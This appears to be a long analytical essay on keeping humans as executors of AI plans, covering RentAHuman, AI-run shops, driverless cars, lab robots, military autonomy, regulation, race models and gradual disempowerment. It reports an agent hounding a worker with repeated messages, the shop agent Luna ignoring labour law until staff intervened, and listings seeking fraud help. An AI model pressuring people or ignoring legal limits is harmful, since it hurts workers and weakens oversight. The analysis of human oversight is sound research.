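A business can connect AI agents that can't do physical work with people willing to do it for them. RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets an agent search for people by skill, place and price. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the client describes the task, the location and the proof it wants, such as a photograph. The client or its agent then chooses a worker, and the platform holds the payment until the client approves the proof. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports a commission of 18%, so a task that pays the worker $100 costs the client $118.

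People signed up quickly. More than 130 had joined the day after the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*. The site showed over 470,000 profiles later in February, when Futurism published *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put the figure at more than 776,000 in July, and it has hardly changed since, with about 787,000 in December.

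AI agents have had little work for people to do. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analyzed 779 job listings. Only 72 were labeled as posted by an agent, while 676 (87%) were labeled "human". Users or the platform set these labels, and YeckehZaare could not verify them. Only about half of the jobs required a person to be physically somewhere. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of 303 listings had reached the site through software connections. Both results can be right, because a person can use software to post a job they thought of themselves.

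*La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) says some workers told reporters that they had received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid. According to Futurism, the *Wired* writer Reece Rogers offered himself for hire at $20 an hour, then at $5, and got no messages. He was accepted almost at once for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic's office, but it turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up.

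RentAHuman is therefore much better evidence that people will take orders from an AI than that agents have many orders to give. The lack of demand is not surprising, because a company that wants a parcel collected can already call a courier, and an agent that can use a browser can book one online. An agent needs a special marketplace only for errands that no existing business will do.

### Shops with an AI manager

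An AI that runs a shop gives people steadier work. On 1 April 2026, the start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which is based on Anthropic's model Claude. The two companies had worked together on a simpler experiment in 2025, which put Claude in charge of a vending machine. According to Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, the machine did poor business and the model went through an identity crisis.

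Luna received $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, with instructions to make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna chose the goods, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with the camera off. Luna hired two full-time shop workers, according to Fortune (2026), and Andon Labs is their legal employer. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says such businesses have no human "decision-makers".

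The shop has lost money. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after about five months. Revenue was about $20,000, and Anthropic's bill for the AI was about the same. Luna had priced one book at $48 that normally sells for $25.

The real loss is probably larger, because Andon Labs must be paying for something outside the budget. The original budget and the revenue add up to $120,000, and the shop had spent just under $60,000 of that. The lease that News Anyway describes costs $7,500 a month, so five months' rent and the AI bill together come to $57,500. That leaves about $2,500 for all the stock and two people's wages, which cannot be enough.

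Planning was also expensive here, with an AI bill of about $4,000 a month, enough to pay a full-time employee about $23 an hour. An employer with costs like these can't afford many plans, so it would hire fewer people to carry them out.

Luna was lenient with its staff. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* also stresses that Luna needed this reminder. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. He has also said that more ruthless models made more profit in tests, so owners who care mainly about profit may not choose a manager as mild as Luna.

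Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, Mona stopped ordering any fresh food in the summer because pastries were going to waste. By November the display case was empty and the only thing to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, watched lunchtime customers ask for food and leave, and some said they would not come back. He had the kind of local knowledge that makes someone who carries out a plan valuable, but it evidently did not change Mona's orders.

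Neither experiment compares the AI with a human manager given the same shop and budget, and many new shops lose money. But both experiments show that an AI can find people to carry out its plans before those plans are good.

### Ride-hailing

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber's are the largest example of software that directs human labour, and they predate today's language models. The app chooses the passenger, sets the price and plans the route, and a driver carries out the trip. These services needed human drivers when they began because software could not yet steer a car safely through traffic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities where the law allows it.

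Removing the driver saves a wage but adds other costs. Drivers usually supply, fuel and clean their own cars. The owner of a driverless fleet has to buy the cars and their sensors, and pay people to clean them, charge them and help when one gets stuck. Suppose these extra costs come to $50,000 a year for each car and a driver costs $20 an hour. The driverless car is then cheaper only if it works more than 2,500 hours a year, or about seven hours a day.

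A driverless car that stays busy for 16 hours a day would save $116,800 in wages, far more than its extra cost. A car needed only for a three-hour evening rush would save $21,900, which is less than the extra cost. The company would therefore use driverless cars for the demand that lasts all day and call in human drivers at busy times. If the extra cost fell to $20,000, the company would save money by replacing the evening drivers too.

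A taxi company can therefore replace its drivers gradually, even after self-driving cars work. The drivers who remain may find the job worse, because they get the short shifts. Customers may hardly notice the change, since they already order through an app that decides how the trip will go. The company also needs no new planner, because it can send a car the same instructions for each trip that it has been sending to drivers.

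A human driver's value as a safeguard depends on whether the person or the software makes fewer mistakes. A person can notice that a passenger is ill or refuse to follow a route into a flooded street. But if Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as the company says, putting the person back would hurt more people than it protects. Accidents in a routine task like driving are frequent enough to show which arrangement is safer. The comparison is much harder for rare disasters, which are the reason people on the safety side of the debate want humans to carry out AI plans.

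### Laboratories

A laboratory can also choose between people and machines for a single experiment. Many already own robots that move measured amounts of liquid between small containers, but somebody has to program the robot for each new procedure. Suppose the programming takes 20 hours and each run then needs five minutes of a technician's time, compared with an hour by hand. The robot would save labour only from the 22nd run onwards, so laboratories use robots for experiments they repeat many times and people for most of the others.

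AI shifts this choice towards robots because it can write their programs. If programming takes one hour instead of 20, the robot saves labour from the second run. Cheaper planning makes more experiments worth doing, which creates more work for technicians, but AI also makes the robots that compete with them cheaper to use.

Robots also make it easier to learn from results. When the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed, the AI could not easily distinguish bad advice from bad execution. A robot runs the program as written and can record every step, so its results show more clearly whether the plan was at fault. But it cannot detect that a liquid has turned cloudy unless someone has installed a sensor for that, and it depends on people to supply materials, clear blockages and repair it.

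Automation still does little to speed up experiments that consist mostly of waiting for cells to grow. Forethought expects a shortage of physical infrastructure for experiments to hold back some kinds of technological progress until industry expands, and removing technicians does not relieve that shortage.

### Taking instructions one step at a time

The protection that people provide when they carry out an AI's plan depends partly on how much of it they see. The retailer's buyer sees a full page of instructions and has time to question an order that looks too large. A warehouse worker taking instructions from an AI through an earpiece may hear only which box to lift next and which lorry to put it on. If the boxes hold kettles with a dangerous fault, the worker has no way to know, and the next instruction arrives before they have time to ask.

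Some people accept work without being told its purpose. Pérez Colomé reports that one RentAHuman listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, and somebody did the job. It was probably harmless, but people can't refuse a task because of its purpose if they don't know what the purpose is. Mehta and Deshkumar found some listings that sought help with fraud or impersonation.

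An AI can also press a worker harder than a busy manager would. After Rogers ignored the job with the flowers, the agent sent him ten messages, sometimes only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email. He could afford to ignore them because he had a salary from *Wired*, but someone who needs the $110 might find that harder.

People who follow an AI's step-by-step directions still contribute something of their own. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for problems. The employees knew their own hours and had an interest in getting them right. The lab also gave them a legal employer other than the AI. The barista in Stockholm knew just as much about his customers, but the café kept following the AI's orders. Workers' knowledge makes a plan safer only if they can stop the work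 or reach somebody who can change the plan.

People also remain scarcer than software agents. An AI that can act through software may be able to run a thousand copies of an agent within minutes. If its plan needs a thousand people, it has to find them, pay them and keep them turning up, and any of them may tell others about the plan. A marketplace with hundreds of thousands of idle profiles makes people easier to find. It also makes refusal less effective, since the agent can offer the same step to the next person on the list.

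## Does military competition remove human executors faster than markets do?

A shop may lose a few sales if it takes an hour to carry out a plan, but a gun crew that takes that long may find that its target has driven away or that the enemy has located the guns. Armies therefore seem likely to stop relying on people sooner than firms do. They already have in some kinds of fighting, but mainly for steering weapons. In the best-documented cases where AI plans an attack, people still carry it out.

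A rival shop profits from the kettle retailer's delays without looking for them, whereas an enemy looks for delays and plans how to exploit them. In September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator. Trained people are scarce because the enemy kills them and their replacements may need months of training. A country that loses a war may not get another chance, while a firm that automates too late can often copy its rival the following year.

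In peacetime, though, armies face less pressure than firms, because an army can go for decades without an enemy to expose its slowness, while a shopkeeper learns every day whether customers prefer a rival. The pressure is strongest during a war.

### Planning, steering and authorising

Suppose an AI on a brigade's staff proposes that two drones attack an ammunition store at nine in the evening. An officer authorises the use of force. A crew charges the batteries, drives to the launch site and launches the drones on time. A pilot steers each drone to the store. An army can automate any of these jobs and leave the others to people. Most of the public argument about "killer robots" concerns the officer, whose work resembles a reviewer's, rather than the crew and the pilot, who carry out the plan.

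### Drones that finish the flight alone

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by watching video from its camera. The link between pilot and drone tends to fail near the target, because the drone drops behind trees and hills and enemy jammers are often close by. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. A computer on the drone then finds the marked shape in each new image and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs the link.

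In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The table uses the midpoint of each range and assumes, for illustration, that a drone costs $500, the guidance adds $100 and each flight takes 30 minutes of a pilot's time.

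| | Pilot steers to the end | Software steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that hit | 15% | 75% |
| Drones used per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Cost of drones per hit | $3,333 | $800 |
| Pilot's time per hit | 3 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

An army short of pilots would get five times as many hits from the ones it has. Easier targets or better pilots may explain part of that gain, since Bondar's ranges are general wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial. But even half that gain would be hard for an army to turn down.

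The software replaces only a small part of the pilot's work. The pilot still flies most of the route and chooses the target, and the plan need not come from an AI. Both sides also get around jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Its wide use despite these drawbacks suggests that commanders mainly want hits and care less about whether a person or a computer does the final steering.

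More drones can also mean more work for people. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to start operating by 1 October 2027. A memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) includes a deadline for directing the military services on robotics career fields.

### Automatic air defence

Navies automated some of their defences decades ago because the warning time was too short for people to respond. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The US Army's Patriot missile system also has an automatic mode.

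During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, two British and one American. Paul Scharre describes both cases in *Army of None* (2018). In the first, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the crew accepted the classification and fired. In the second, a crew tracking what looked like a ballistic missile brought its launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further command and hit a US Navy jet.

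The crew that shot down the Tornado controlled the weapon, but they were close to being nominal executors, since they acted on a label that they had little time or information to question. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error could kill someone. For example, if the software misidentified one flight in 20,000, it would misidentify about two in 41,000.

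### AI-made battle plans and human crews

The US Air Force has tested AI that only plans. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software and military staff work on the same battle problems. In the second experiment, in August 2025, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes to look through those for a single problem.

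Some of those solutions would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would still have to check the plans and make the decision, but he expected the error rate to fall. The developers had only two weeks to build their programs. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the US Department of War.

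The third experiment went better for the software. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, from the Air Force Test Center, reports that AI systems took less than a minute to write a course of action covering routes, fuel, timing and risk. The best system's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options passed. The officer in charge said his team saw no hallucinations (facts invented by the AI), according to Breaking Defense (2026). The comparison favours the software because it sets the best program against typical human performance. The Air Force was also assessing its own project, and it measured only the plans, not the results of carrying them out.

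Suppose crews need two hours to arm their aircraft and reach the target. Cutting planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole operation from 139 minutes to 121, or by 13%. As in electronic trading, almost all the remaining delay is in execution. But bombs still have to be loaded and aircraft still have to fly, so removing the crew might save only a small part of the two hours.

AI has so far reduced the need for planners more clearly than the need for crews. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors and helps staff choose targets. The corps estimated that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 during the Iraq war, although the guns and aircraft still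 needed crews.

In Gaza, Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, according to a 2024 investigation by *+972 Magazine*. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently. Either way, people carried out the strikes. But a pilot who receives only coordinates and a time can hardly judge whether the right person is at the address. Such a pilot provides much less protection than the retailer's buyer who knows the manufacturers.

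NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. New passages in the doctrine's chapter on the future describe a move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They also warn that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon answered that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the new passages because they are about the future.

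### Why commanders keep people

A commander needs to know what a weapon will do before ordering its use. If soldiers advance because they expect their own drones to ignore everything south of a road, an unpredictable drone may kill them. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that hastily fielded weapons could cause friendly fire, and that an enemy might trick the weapons into harming people in a country that hosts American forces. The host could then close its bases or airspace to the United States, which would be a far greater loss than the weapon.

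Machines also fail in unfamiliar conditions, which an enemy can create with smoke, netting and decoys. Decoys fool people as well, but different people make different mistakes. If 100 pilots each have a 5% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, about five will probably do so. If 100 drones run the same software and a new decoy has a 5% chance of fooling it, usually none will attack the wrong vehicle, but occasionally all 100 will. The average number of errors is the same, but a commander may reasonably fear the second case more.

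A military that wants reliable weapons may still test them poorly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

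### When both sides speed up

Even if each army gains by removing people, both may end up less safe. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagine two opposing swarms of autonomous weapons that watch each other closely. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and fires. The other returns fire within seconds, before either government can find out that nobody meant to attack. Nobody can test how the two swarms' programs will interact, because each side keeps its program secret.

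Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Regulators could respond with rules that halt trading after a sudden fall, but two countries at war have no higher authority that can stop the fighting while people work out what happened.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, adds that speed may encourage a country to strike first. In *When Speed Kills* (2019) he argues that countries which fear losing faster will feel more pressure to escalate. A simple calculation illustrates the point. Let F be the cost of a war that a country starts, S the cost of a war that its enemy starts, and p the probability that the enemy is about to attack. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first has the lower expected cost when

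p > F / S

If F is 40 and S is 100, the country should strike once it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. If faster weapons raise S, the harm from being hit first, to 200, the threshold drops to 20%. A country that thinks an attack is 30% likely should then strike, when before it should have waited, even though neither country has become more hostile.

Under the same formula, some automation could calm a crisis. A defence that reliably stops a surprise attack lowers S, so waiting is less dangerous for its owner. Keeping people out of the aircraft may help too. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said the likely deaths of 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. People were operating that drone remotely, so his restraint is evidence for the benefit of keeping crews out of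 danger, but not about the effect of removing them from control.

The argument that a flash war could happen is therefore plausible but mostly theoretical. It is strongest for weapons that can attack quickly and in large numbers, and weak for a gun that only shoots at missiles approaching its own ship. It is also a better reason to keep people involved at the moment of attack than to keep them in every role, since a human driving a supply lorry does nothing to stop two swarms from firing at each other.

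### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. It defined these as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to steer the weapon or fire each shot, because a commander could exercise such judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds and attacks its target.

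The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. Vincent's December account of the Pentagon's plans mentions no new version, so the 2023 text may still be in force.

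An AI that only recommends an attack is not itself a weapon under that definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring AI-made plans under the directive even where people carry them out, but it would not require people to perform any of the steps.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill, approved in June, has more detailed requirements, including human supervision, ways to intervene or stop a weapon, and records of how it selected targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to Liang. The Senate draft again protects human judgement and the power to intervene, but a machine could still carry out the attack.

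The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about judgement too. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The limits, as Mondaq describes them, did not stop Claude from helping to plan an attack that people would carry out, and they did not require a person to steer every weapon.

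In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label historically applied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge in California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

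NSPM-11 also requires the armed forces to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their systems. Here the pressure on Anthropic came from its customer rather than from a faster competitor. An army's suppliers may have to accept less human control than they think safe, even if no enemy has yet forced the army to reduce it.

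International talks have not produced a binding rule. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that countries gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions need consensus among the convention's 128 members, so a single country can block them.

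Proposals from the Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots would limit autonomous weapons without requiring a person to carry out every attack. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Existing humanitarian law, which still applies, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, but it does not require a person to steer the weapon.

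Nuclear policy comes closer to reserving the act itself for humans. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment. The American defence act for 2025 also states, as policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in executing such a decision. By contrast, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate's 2027 draft would likewise prohibit AI from deciding to launch. Neither would clearly stop a machine from carrying out a launch that a person had ordered.

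Part of the American commitment may have weakened. Biden's 2024 guidance on AI in national security prohibited agencies from removing people from those nuclear steps, but NSPM-11 rescinds the memorandum behind that guidance along with "associated guidance". However, the policy in the 2025 act is separate, and a classified annex may contain new limits.

The Soviet Union faced the same choice in the 1980s, when it built Perimeter, a system to retaliate if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. The officers would have had little information and a checklist to follow, so they might have been little more than nominal executors. Still, they would have had to act for any launch to happen, and they could have refused.

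## Must firms and states follow once a rival removes its human executors?

Suppose the kettle retailer has a single rival, and both chains have people carry out their AI's plans. Each earns $10 million a year. If one replaces those people with an agent, it responds faster and takes customers from the other, so it earns $14 million and its rival earns $4 million. If both do, neither gains customers, accidents become more common, and each earns $7 million. The table lists the retailer's earnings first and the rival's second, in millions of dollars.

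| | Rival keeps executors | Rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer keeps executors | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Retailer removes them | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If the rival keeps its executors, the retailer earns $14 million by removing its own and $10 million by keeping them. If the rival has already removed them, the retailer earns $7 million by following and $4 million by holding out. Either way, the retailer earns more by removing its executors, and the same is true for the rival. The two chains end up with $7 million each, although both would rather have stayed at $10 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both chains know exactly how many accidents to expect.

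### When can a firm hold out?

These earnings are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. For example, a chain that removes its executors might take $6 million of business from its rival, while its accidents cost $2 million more than it saves in wages. If only one chain does this, it earns 10 + 6 − 2 = 14, and its rival earns 10 − 6 = 4. If both do, the business they take from each other cancels out, and each earns 10 − 2 = 8. The table has 7 because two fast agents can also trigger mistakes in each other, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010.

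Without a rival, the retailer would keep its executors, because they are worth $2 million a year to it. If removing them saved more in wages than the resulting accidents cost, it would remove them even with no rival. Competition is to blame only when a firm would like to keep its executors but can't afford to because of a rival.

How often this happens depends on how easily customers switch. If only 40% of the business that could move does, the first chain to remove its executors earns 10 + 2.4 − 2 = 10.4, so it still gains a little. But the other chain earns 7.6 by keeping its executors and 7 by following, so it keeps them. With these numbers, a firm has to follow its rival only when more than half of that business moves, and no firm removes its executors when less than a third moves. Share traders could switch to a faster exchange at once, so the New York Stock Exchange had little choice.

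A firm can also hold out if its own failures are expensive enough. Suppose again that all the customers are willing to switch, but removing the executors adds an expected loss of F million dollars a year. Moving first pays only if 14 − F is more than 10, and following pays only if 7 − F is more than 4, so both chains keep their executors once F is above 4. This works only if the firm itself bears the loss, and fines or liability could make it bear more. Bankruptcy limits how much a rare disaster deters a firm, because the owners can lose no more than the firm is worth. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million a year, which is well above the $4 million threshold. But if the chain is worth only $100 million, its owners count the danger as $1 million a year and remove the executors anyway.

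Customers who pay extra for human execution give chains a reason to keep their executors, just as costly failures do. If these customers' extra spending is worth more than $4 million a year to a chain that keeps its executors, both chains will keep theirs. But customers can only pay extra for human execution if they can tell whether it happened. A café's customers know whether a person made their coffee, while someone who buys a kettle doesn't know who placed the order with the factory.

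Firms that meet year after year have another way out. Each chain can keep its executors for as long as the other does, and remove them for good if the other removes its own. A chain that breaks this understanding earns 14 for one year and 7 a year from then on. If δ is the chance that the two are still competing a year later, keeping the executors pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 7δ/(1 − δ)

which comes to δ ≥ 4/7, or about 57%. The understanding is fragile because each chain has to notice what the other is doing. If a chain could get away with it for four years, δ would have to be at least 87%. Nominal executors make it easy to get away with. The rival can point to an employee who runs the AI's scripts every morning and truthfully say that a person carries out its plans.

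### A race with one winner

The prospect of meeting again doesn't help if a single win ends the contest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can win by reducing safety when μ is low.

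Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at s = μ/(en), so

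probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
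| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity usually increase the danger. But adding rivals can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ (the importance of capability) at 10 and e (enmity) at 0.5, the risk drops from 0.75% with two teams to 0.04% with five.

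The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team then wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, it accepts an 80% risk of disaster, because any more caution would let the runner-up threaten its lead. If nobody knew how close the race was, the leader would have less reason to take that much risk.

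Human executors can count as a precaution in this model, since they slow a team down and make its work safer. The model fits an AI developer that believes the first to build a very powerful system will win everything, but it fits the kettle trade poorly, because a shop that falls behind can usually catch up.

The finding about knowledge is compatible with the need for firms to watch each other when they compete every year, because the two concern different information. A company could let outsiders check who carries out its AI's plans without telling them how good its next model is.

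### How much would a country give up?

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research institute RAND, estimates what a whole economy could gain from agents. In his "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In his "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers, and agents can help make more agents. The two economies produce

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

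Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, which grows with spending on computers, and each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between one and ten. Research raises A in both worlds. In Tool World, AI adds 10% to 90% to each human researcher's output, but in Agent World it can also do the research by itself.

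Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain parameters each time. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the runs, in which agents were inefficient and computers were scarce.

The average of 3.6 overstates the typical result. Tool World grew by 2.0% a year, and an economy that grows 2.6 percentage points faster is only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. Even with a steady lead of 3.8 points, it would be only about 2.1 times as large. The average is higher because a few runs ended in explosive growth, which left Agent World's economy several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's.

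Sytsma assumes the agents are already safe, so his numbers include the benefits of agents but none of the disasters. He also says it is unsurprising that Agent World usually wins, because he defined Tool World as limited by human population growth. The comparison shows how much a shortage of people could hold Tool World back if AI can never replace them, but not whether AI will be able to replace them.

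Tool World bans AIs from doing independent research as well as from acting. An artifact-only arrangement would allow that research. A million copies of an AI could work on proofs, chip designs and computer programs day and night without anyone's help, and people would be needed only to use the results. This research drives the fastest growth in Sytsma's model. Growth rose only slightly in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the researchers, and took off where they made up 90% or more. Keeping human executors should therefore set a country back by less than Sytsma's gap. Experiments that need human hands would still hold it back, but his model can't be used to estimate by how much.

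Sytsma also calculates that, to make up for slower growth until 2045, Tool World's safety would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on how much a country dislikes risk. For a catastrophe that cost as much as 100 years of output, Tool World would be the better choice if it lowered the probability by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. He calls this threshold relatively modest.

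His model contains no rival countries, so it cannot show whether a state has to follow one. In most runs Agent World starts to pull ahead within 10 to 15 years, so a country that wanted to see how a rival's agents turned out before deciding might have less than a decade to do so. After 20 years, a rival with an economy 1.7 times as large could spend 70% more on its armed forces while devoting the same share of its economy to them. Even a country content with slower growth might then feel that it had to follow.

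### Gradual erosion or slow adoption?

Firms usually remove their executors gradually. A retailer might let an agent send emails this year and change prices the next. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence through many small steps like these, without any AI seizing power. Firms and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need weakens as AI takes over the work. The losses can also reinforce each other, since a company that earns a great deal with few employees has the money and a reason to lobby against rules that require employees.

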